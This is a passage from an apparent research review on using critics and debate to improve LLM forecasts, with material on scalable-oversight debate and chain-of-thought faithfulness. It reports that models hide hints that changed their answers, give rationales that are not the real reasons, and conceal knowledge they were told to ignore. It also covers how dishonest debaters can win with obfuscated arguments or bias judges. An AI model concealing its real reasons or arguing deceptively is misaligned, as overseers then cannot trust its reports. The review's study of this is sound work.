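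Discussion doesn't necessarily make larger models' confidence worse at distinguishing right judgments from wrong ones. In Ji's experiment with three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, the copies were more confident in a randomly chosen right judgment than in a randomly chosen wrong one 53.5% of the time before the exchange and 60.6% afterwards, where chance would give 50%. But a copy's confidence after the exchange was still correlated far more strongly with its earlier confidence (0.69) than with whether it was right (0.10).

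### Two debaters who both expect to win

Debates can reveal overconfidence even when the truth is unknown. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should average 50%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used this to test ten models from 2024 and early 2025 in 60 debates on six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and privately stated its chance of winning after each one.

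Prasad and Nguyen then repeated the experiment with copies of the same model on both sides. They told each copy that its opponent was equally capable, and in one version they also told it that each side had exactly a 50% chance of winning.

| | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies, equally capable opponent | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
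| Copies, opponent could see the stated chance | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Copies, told that the chance was 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. Reading the opponent's objections made the debaters more confident on average. Reasoning models were no better than the others. Telling copies of the same model debating each other their true chance of winning removed the bias at the start, but their confidence still rose by seven percentage points.

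The timing may have encouraged this. Each model estimated its chances of winning after writing its own speech but before receiving the opponent's speech from the same round. For its final estimate, it had all three of its own speeches but only two of its opponent's. A rational debater would have expected the missing speech to be about as good as its own, but a model that based its estimate only on the available speeches would tend to overestimate its chances.

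The models were predicting whether they would win, and had not chosen which side to defend. A debater can rightly think that it is winning with a false position, so the figures don't directly measure whether debate makes models believe false claims. But a forecaster that can answer every objection may mistake its success in the argument for evidence about the event. Both sides became more confident during the debates, which shows that this evidence would be biased in the forecaster's favour.

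### Partners, rounds and something to check

These experiments give some support to using different models, keeping discussions short and giving the critic something it can check. None of them tested all three together while keeping everything else the same. The support for using different models is also weaker than it looks, because in both Collaborative Calibration and AlignVQA, only the initial answers came from different models. The models that argued were all copies of GPT-3.5 in Collaborative Calibration and of Phi-4 in AlignVQA.

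Making copies of a model answer more randomly doesn't seem to be a substitute for using different models. When Bertalanič and Fortuna tried this with Qwen, the copies disagreed more at the start, and the group more often included the right answer. After three rounds, they agreed almost as much as they had without the added randomness, and their accuracy had hardly changed. Reducing the number of other copies each one could see from nine to two also didn't raise accuracy above that of copies working alone.

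The evidence for keeping discussions short is more direct. Extra rounds raised AlignVQA's calibration error on the medical questions from 0.146 to 0.188, which removed about a fifth of its reported improvement over Gemma. The arithmetic accuracy of Ministral's groups fell from 27.7% to 18.3% after the first exchange and recovered only to 20.7% after the second. But Qwen's groups got more arithmetic problems right with each round. Another round can help if the models are still correcting mistakes, but is more likely to do harm once they mostly repeat themselves or copy the majority.

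Having evidence to check an answer against may matter most, but a search tool doesn't always provide it. In Lacombe and colleagues' climate test, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. The original reports are online with the confidence labels printed beside the statements, so the model may have found the answers there. Hobor and colleagues chose statistics that they calculated from raw data and that did not appear in published sources. When they gave four models web search on a sample of these questions, estimates made with search were closer to the truth than those made without it only 39.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet's median error more than doubled.

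The outcome of a forecasting question is like those statistics, because no page contains it before the event. A search may find related facts that the forecaster then gives too much weight. A critic with a search tool is more likely to help with details such as the date of the Alaska summit or the exact phrase that Starbucks had to use, which are more like the climate labels.

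## Whether critics help the people and models who judge a forecast

A critic can help someone who reads the exchange even if it doesn't change the forecaster's probability. In Chang and colleagues' tournament, when readers changed their forecasts after seeing other people's justifications, about 85% of the changes were improvements. But the people who wrote those justifications had no reason to mislead anyone. Research on AI debate covers what happens to the reader, usually called the judge, when the writer knows more and may be arguing for the wrong answer.

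### Lies, refutations and very long arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems are given a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements, and a human judge reads the debate and picks a winner. Each system tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

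This is because an opponent can narrow the dispute. Suppose one debater says a ceasefire will hold because both armies have withdrawn their artillery. An opponent who knows this is false can name one battery that is still in place. The first debater must then give up the claim or defend a smaller one about that battery, and the dispute can keep narrowing until the judge only has to look at a single photograph. If the judge rules against any debater who lies, the opponent can beat a liar by showing that one statement is false.

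Irving and colleagues formalize this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. With perfect debaters, a judge who can solve only the easy problems in the class P can correctly judge problems in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a compelling lie may win on some questions, such as which of two immigration policies would benefit society more.

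The main objection is that a judge can't treat an unrefuted argument as sound, because some arguments are too long to refute. A dishonest debater can present hundreds of plausible steps, at least one of them wrong, without either side being able to find the mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such an "obfuscated argument" as one where the opponent can do no better than guess at random. If one of 200 steps is wrong and the judge has time to check only one, a random guess exposes the mistake 0.5% of the time.

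Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have replied by changing the rules of debate. In their "doubly-efficient" debate (2023), an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, however much its dishonest opponent has. In their "prover-estimator" debate (2025), one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

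*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of the 2023 protocol that shows how much sampling such guarantees require. One debater states a probability at each step, and the other can stop the argument to dispute it. The judge then estimates only the disputed probability by sampling, for example from human judgments. The number of samples doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to errors in the steps. Even if an error of one percentage point in the steps can move the conclusion by no more than one point, the formula requires more than 19 million samples. The constants come from a worst-case proof, so a practical version might need far fewer.

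Holland and colleagues worry that a debate can reach the correct verdict and still distort the judge's other beliefs. A debater can often win with any of several sets of accurate statements, and can choose the one that also pushes the judge towards an unrelated conclusion. Small biases in each round can add up over a long debate. For example, someone who reads a debate about a ceasefire and then forecasts the country's election could be misled about the election, even if everything they read about the ceasefire was true.

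### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

After early experiments with image classification and physics questions, researchers tested debate on reading comprehension. The debaters could read a story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the question, the possible answers and the debate. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) held longer debates between people and let the judge ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer.

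Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. The software marked which quotations came from the story, so judges could trust those quotations without trusting the debater.

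Much of this improvement probably comes from hiding the story from the judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the experiments to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. When the judge can't see the story, debate helps partly by supplying the missing passages, so judges who already have the evidence would have to benefit in some other way.

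Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat, because the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. It also compares consultancy to the ordinary case of deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But there the model usually argues for the answer it considers most likely, so it should be right more than half the time.

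### How debate and consultancy change a judge's confidence

The most direct evidence on calibration comes from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

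In each session, a judge called a claim true or false, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, had three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o, and then answered again. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides in the 448 debate sessions, and one copy argued a randomly assigned side in the 448 consultancy sessions. The models could cite reliable and unreliable sources, which the judges couldn't open.

The last column of the table gives the Brier score judges would have received if they had always stated their group's average accuracy.

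| | Share correct | Brier score | Score for stating the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

Debate improved judges' Brier score by 0.041. Judges were right more often, which explains 0.023 of the improvement. The other 0.018 must come from better calibration or better discrimination between their right and wrong answers. Consultancy worsened the score by 0.069. Judges were right about as often as before, but their confidence became a much worse guide to when they were right. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points with consultancy and 10 with debate.

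So an adviser who justifies an answer unopposed can worsen a reader's calibration, as the rationalization hypothesis predicts, and an opponent can prevent this. Even with debate, the judges remained overconfident and would have scored better by saying they were 70% sure of every answer.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Rahman and colleagues ran the debates second, with 51 people they had chosen from the consultancy group for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These people had already practised the task, and although their Brier score before debate was no better than the whole group's before consultancy, careful people may still learn more from a discussion. Second, judges may not have treated the confidence scale as a probability. The reported percentages imply that judges who started with a confidence of 40 or less were right about half the time, as expected if they were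 guessing and chose low numbers to show they were unsure. Scoring "20" as a 20% chance of being right makes them look badly calibrated. Fewer than a tenth of sessions started this way, so the scale problem probably doesn't explain the main result.

The result also depends on how often the single adviser is right. Combining Rahman and colleagues' subgroups, judges were right 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who argued for the right answer, and 37% after hearing one who argued for the wrong answer. If an adviser is right a share q of the time, and judges respond to it in the same way, then

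judges' accuracy = 0.84 × q + 0.37 × (1 − q)

When q is about 0.7, this equals the 70% that judges reached after debate. If a single adviser is right more often than that, judges would be more accurate with it than they were after debate. This estimate is rough and doesn't measure calibration, but it means the case for adding an opponent is strongest when the adviser is unreliable or dishonest.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided the selection problem by giving each participant only one exchange. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, with no hidden text. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the percentages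 correspond to only 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the final nine-point difference could easily be chance. Part of the difference in improvement comes from the debate group's lower starting accuracy.

Judgments made with high confidence after a debate were right more often. Across the single-judge and group experiments, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85. If we read the scale as a probability, those confident judges were still overconfident by at least ten points. Majority votes among the judges were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve judges' individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

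Debate helped AI judges less consistently. When Carro and colleagues didn't tell the judges what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop wasn't statistically significant, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate reduced these copies' accuracy from 13% to 8%, while the accuracy of copies with a true belief rose from 91% to 93%. Both groups moved slightly further towards what they already believed, even though they had read arguments for both sides.

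### What the critic's first message adds

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a procedure closer to ordinary criticism. A strong model answers a programming or logic problem. Another copy of that model, the critic, decides whether the answer is right and explains why. A weaker model then judges the answer. In the comparison without a critic, the first model defends its own answer. No model has to argue for something it considers false, and the judge can see the whole problem.

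Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The table shows how many points the critic added and how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain with critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
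| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The three large gains are statistically significant, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The critic helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. Replacing the critic with a second model that defended its own answer didn't produce the same gain on the programming problems, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit.

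Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs where the critic helped, removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time. This suggests that one independent critique may be useful to someone reading a forecast, and that extending it into a long argument may add little.

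The critic helped in the three pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but not in the two where it was about as good. The judges in those two pairs also checked less when they had a critic to read, and often just summarised what it had written. With only five pairs, this explanation is tentative, because a measure unrelated to success would still rank all three successes above both failures one time in ten by chance.

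Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's blog post about the experiments, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives an example of each outcome. One problem asked for a tree, a branching network of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through the case of three points and a total of 3. The program was wrong because it didn't reject that total, even though the minimum for three points is 5.

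In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge included this case in a table of checks but wrongly treated the program as having a special rule for zero, so the judge confidently rejected the objection. Its answer looked like careful checking, and a reader who trusted its reasons would also have been misled.

In the successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so a developer could have got similar verdicts by asking the critic alone. The judge would matter more if the critic were dishonest or had a stake in the result, but these critics were free to say what they thought. The experiment also scored verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect" rather than probabilities, so a judge could have reached better verdicts while becoming more overconfident.

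### People who forecast with an AI's help

In some experiments, people talk with an AI before answering questions about the future. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants ten two-option questions, including trivia and short-term forecasts such as whether the S&P 500 share index would rise. Most participants chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn money by persuading them. Participants could earn money for right answers and knew that the advice might be unhelpful.

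| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude did more good than people did when it argued for the right answer, and more harm when it argued for the wrong one. It would need to be right about 55% of the time for its help to outweigh the harm. These figures combine forecasts with trivia. For forecasts, Claude saw recent trends rather than the answer and was instructed to treat the outcome it thought most likely as correct, so it could mislead someone even when honestly trying to help.

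Claude's confident style may explain part of its influence. It used words such as "definitely" and "completely" more often than the human persuaders did, and participants were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. This analysis was exploratory, and such words may go along with other features of Claude's writing. But if readers respond to tone, an overconfident rationale will tend to make them overconfident too. As the quiz went on, participants followed Claude's wrong advice less often, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no clear decline in how often they followed its right advice.

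An earlier experiment found that even an assistant designed to be overconfident could help. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on the last day of 2023. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo told to follow good forecasting practice, and others could consult a version told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. Average errors were 24% lower than the control group's with the assistant told to follow good practice and 28% lower with the overconfident one.

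The similarity depends heavily on one question, about Bitcoin. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. People also didn't simply copy the assistants. The overconfident assistant, when asked directly, overestimated the number of commercial flights by 46%, yet the people using it had the smallest errors on that question. They may have used the conversation for background facts and ignored the forecast. The main forecasts were single numbers without probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether an overconfident assistant made people overconfident.

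Even a perfectly rational reader may struggle to benefit from an AI's forecast without knowing how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can adjust their forecast towards the AI's and be sure of improving it on average. In their basic model, errors follow a normal distribution and the score is the average squared error. A safe adjustment exists only if

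shared error < AI signal × noise share

Shared error is the largest covariance the person thinks possible between their own errors and the AI's. AI signal is the smallest covariance they think possible between the AI's forecast and the truth. Noise share is the fraction of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If the noise share is 30%, the shared error must be less than 30% of the AI signal for the person to benefit safely. Good forecasters have less room to benefit safely because their noise share is lower. With a noise share of 10%, the shared error must be less than 10% of the AI signal.

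The condition is easy to meet if the person and the AI tend to make opposite errors. But Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction in data from forecasting and social science. Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced this correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Knowing the AI's record lets a person benefit from any new information in its forecast, so published scores on resolved questions may help a reader more than a longer rationale.

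### No quotation settles a forecast

Debate works best when the judge can check something decisive. In the reading experiments, a genuine quotation could show which answer was right, and in the programming experiments, the judge could work through an example. But when someone makes a forecast, no document contains the outcome, and both debaters can support their sides with accurate quotations. Rahman and colleagues excluded claims whose truth depended on the date, so their results come from questions much easier to settle than forecasts.

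A debate about a forecast may have no honest side. If the evidence supports a 60% chance that a ceasefire will hold, "it will hold" and "it will collapse" both misrepresent the evidence. A judge who decides that the first side argued better and says 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.24 for saying 60%. Debate can also make a lopsided question look more balanced than it is. If an event has a 95% chance and a skilful opponent persuades the judge to say 80%, the expected score worsens from 0.048 to 0.070. Elasky and colleagues' procedure suits forecasts better in this respect, because the critic can agree.

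The original argument for debate still applies when a judge can check a claim behind the forecast, such as the date of the Alaska summit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. For forecasts, this would separate the disputes a judge can settle now from those that must wait for the outcome.

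Developers can use resolved questions to test whether a critic is good enough to help. They could have the judge and the critic forecast each event separately, then let the judge revise after reading the critic's first message. If the critic's forecasts are no better than the judge's at separating events that happened from events that didn't, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the judge will gain little from reading the critic's message. Scoring the judge's forecasts before and after the revision would also show whether a persuasive critic had made the judge overconfident.

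## Whether the reasons given are the real ones

Critics and judges usually see only the reasons a forecaster writes down, which may not be the ones that produced its forecast. Suppose a model gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting until June and explains that both armies have withdrawn their artillery. If it actually chose 70% because one article called the truce "durable", a critic can refute the claim about the artillery and the model can keep its forecast by giving another reason.

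Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer, whether or not its claims about the world are true. Criticizing an unfaithful rationale may still improve calibration, because the critic's objection gives the model new evidence. The exposure hypothesis, however, requires the written reasons to contain the assumptions behind the forecast.

### Planting a cue

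The most common test of faithfulness is to plant a cue that changes the model's answer and then check whether the explanation mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version in which researchers start with questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep only the cases where the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the written reasoning mentions that the hint influenced the answer.

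*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the position. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged about 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a rationale that looks thorough may not give the real reasons.

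In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same kinds of hints to 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across hint types, the rate was lowest (35.5%) when the hint concerned the model's own earlier answer. This is worrying for the use of critics, because a forecaster revising its forecast nearly always has an earlier answer in front of it.

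Those figures come from the models' full reasoning, but a critic may see only the final answer and a short explanation. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) studied 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer, and searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words related to the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers mentioned a hint.

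The word search probably overstates how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint, because words on the list such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can easily appear in a long text for other reasons. It also counted every answer that matched the hint, including any the model would have given anyway. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the search found a relevant word in the reasoning 97.5% of the time, but a language model judging the full reasoning found an acknowledgement only 53.9% of the time. The reasoning can mention the professor without acknowledging that the opinion influenced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of classifying the same cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

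Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false, since any short text omits most of what happens inside a model. They took explanations from three small models that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so those explanations had influenced the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

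Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. A 13% chance per explanation would be enough to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, so a critic who read only one explanation would still usually miss the hint. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's formatting or hidden data.

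### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that the small model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly. They put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after the error |
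|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

In school mathematics, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the error, so a critic who corrected its written steps would have changed few answers. The written steps mattered much more on harder questions, and the kind of error doesn't explain the difference. False statements made only 6.5% of answers wrong in school mathematics, while changed numbers made 64.5% wrong in a harder arithmetic test. The model might have gotten some of the hard questions wrong anyway when it restarted halfway through. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was less likely to follow the errors.

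Forecasting is hard, so these results suggest that a forecaster's written reasoning could matter a good deal. But the errors were inserted by somebody else, so the results don't show whether the model's own steps normally determine its answer. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. A forecaster could similarly get 60% from a learned sense of how often such events happen, and then describe a careful calculation. A critic who found a mistake in that calculation would learn nothing about the 60% itself, which might still be well calibrated.

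### Taking away a forecaster's evidence

The most direct evidence comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which studied two models that the company Eternis had trained for forecasting. The models read news articles, name the outcome they expect and state the probability that they are right.

The researchers removed one article at a time from the smaller model's prompt. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the model's stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs with all the articles, so someone comparing the two rationales would have seen no sign that the article mattered.

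Some of these cases may be noise, because each probability was an average of only three runs. If single runs varied with a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about eight points. Changes of more than five points would then be common even if the article had no effect.

The model disclosed the influence of false evidence much more often. When the researchers added a misleading article, the model adopted its claims and cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted them without mentioning it on only 2.5%. A critic who can check sources would usually know which one to check, because the rationale names the article that misled the forecaster.

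Sarfati and colleagues then made the larger model answer immediately, without reasoning. On the main test set, this answer matched the model's most common answer with reasoning 67% of the time. The model's stated confidence with and without reasoning was also strongly correlated across questions (0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected just 4% of wrong immediate answers.

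The model had therefore mostly settled on its forecast before it wrote any reasons. This fits the rationalization hypothesis and He and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning drifts further towards the first answer. But the forecasts also depended on what the models read. The smaller model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. A critic who brings a new article may therefore help more than one who attacks the reasoning about the old ones. However, nobody criticised these forecasts, so the experiment can't show how the models would have responded to an objection.

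A rationale can also hide the forecaster's use of knowledge it shouldn't have. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models told to ignore what they know about later events with models that really don't know. Models trained to reason at length showed the largest gaps between pretended and real ignorance, although their reasoning looked the cleanest. The paper attributes this to training that teaches them to rationalize predictions, but they may also just remember more. Either way, a critic reading the rationale would not have noticed that the model was using knowledge of later events.

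Sarfati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate whether the smaller model's forecast would prove right, using the model's internal activity rather than its text. The classifier had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. But it was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, so recalibrating the stated probabilities might have worked about as well.

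### Words that sound uncertain

A critic may also judge a forecaster's confidence from the tone of its reasoning. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short phrases in seven models' reasoning predicted the models' confidence. It measured confidence mainly as the probability a model gave to its chosen option, not as a percentage the model stated.

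Many of the phrases meant something different from what a human reader would expect. In a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, "options hmm" and "answer wait let" were associated with higher confidence, while "consider" and "subtract" were associated with lower confidence. "Perhaps" was associated with lower confidence on its own, but the phrase "option perhaps answer" was associated with higher confidence. Even empty repetitions such as "option option" were associated with confidence in several models.

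Ozaki and colleagues then tested whether the phrases linked to high confidence cause it. Telling models to avoid the phrases reduced calibration error in six of the seven models. But telling models to use them also reduced it in five, even though Ozaki and colleagues describe that result as greater overconfidence.

Changes in accuracy make the results harder to interpret. Because the models were overconfident, their average confidence was roughly their accuracy plus their calibration error. By this estimate, telling models to use the phrases raised the confidence of only two models, and it lowered Phi-4 mini's from about 95% to 38%. The instructions clearly changed how the models answered, but the results are weak evidence that the phrases themselves make a model confident.

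The associations still matter to anyone reading a rationale, because a phrase like "Wait, let me check" may sound like a forecaster taking doubt seriously but can accompany high confidence. Tone can still be informative. Ozaki and colleagues cite a study by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2025) in which expressions of uncertainty did track whether answers were right. But the same phrase can raise confidence in one model and lower it in another, so a critic would have to learn from resolved questions what a particular model's hesitations mean. Until then, the stated probability and the model's record are safer guides.

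### What critics find

Even when a rationale is faithful, the critic has to find the step that matters. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step matters in mathematics by having a model restart from each step of its reasoning 50 times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model twice wrote, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time made no difference, but the second led it to find a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

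In the main test, only 1.8% of steps mattered, meaning that they changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Language models asked to identify these steps from the text did poorly, so Du and colleagues trained critics for the task. Of the steps that the better critics ranked highest, 55% to 60% mattered in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions that ended in a right one. Some of the steps that mattered in the wrong solutions may have been easy to identify, because they were often the ones where the model stated its final answer.

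A step can matter without being wrong, so this experiment didn't count flaws. OpenAI researchers had studied flaws more directly. William Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Their measurements also suggested that models could detect some flaws they didn't put into words. Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained critics to find bugs in computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

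Invented flaws are probably more dangerous in forecasting than in code, because they are harder to disprove than a supposed bug. If a critic claims that a forecaster has underrated the effect of winter on a ceasefire, the forecaster may give the objection some weight just because it sounds relevant, as the students in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment did with irrelevant facts.

Yang and colleagues, who built the Prophet Arena benchmark, had a language model score forecasting rationales on their choice of sources, use of evidence, synthesis of evidence, fit between reasons and probability, and recognition of uncertainty. On 170 forecasts, human raters' scores differed from the model's by an average of less than half a point on a scale that went up to 4.

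This agreement shows that people and models have similar ideas of what a sound rationale looks like, but not that either can find the mistake behind a bad forecast. The Starbucks rationale in Li and colleagues' experiment could have scored well on most of these measures even though it was based on a misreading of the question's rules.

Human rationales contain some information about accuracy. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2022) analysed rationales from several forecasting tournaments and found that the best forecasters wrote more about conflicting considerations and made more comparisons with similar past events. Training and teamwork, which improved accuracy, also made rationales more like those of the best forecasters.

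Demanding such rationales won't necessarily improve forecasts. In Chang and colleagues' tournament, rewarding good habits worked less well than rewarding accuracy, and in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, Bayesian instructions made forecasts worse. A critic who notices that a rationale has no base rate should therefore supply one and see whether the forecast changes, because asking the forecaster to mention one may improve only the rationale.

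### Checks that need no rationale

A critic can also ignore the reasons and ask the forecaster related questions. Let A be the event that a ceasefire holds until June, and B the event that the two sides sign a peace treaty by then. Suppose a model gives these answers to three separate questions:

- P(A) = 0.6
- P(B given A) = 0.5
- P(A and B) = 0.4

The first two imply that P(A and B) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the three answers can't all be right. If the model treated its probabilities as fair prices for bets, someone could make money from it whatever happened. They would buy half of a $1 bet on A for 30 cents. They would also pay 50 cents for a $1 bet on B that the model refunds if A doesn't happen. Finally, they would sell the model a $1 bet on both events for 40 cents. All this costs them 40 cents, and they always get 50 back:

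| Outcome | Half bet on A | Bet on B given A | Bet they sold | Total | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire holds, treaty signed | 50¢ | 100¢ | −100¢ | 50¢ | 10¢ |
| Ceasefire holds, no treaty | 50¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ | 50¢ | 10¢ |
| Ceasefire collapses | 0¢ | 50¢ refund | 0¢ | 50¢ | 10¢ |

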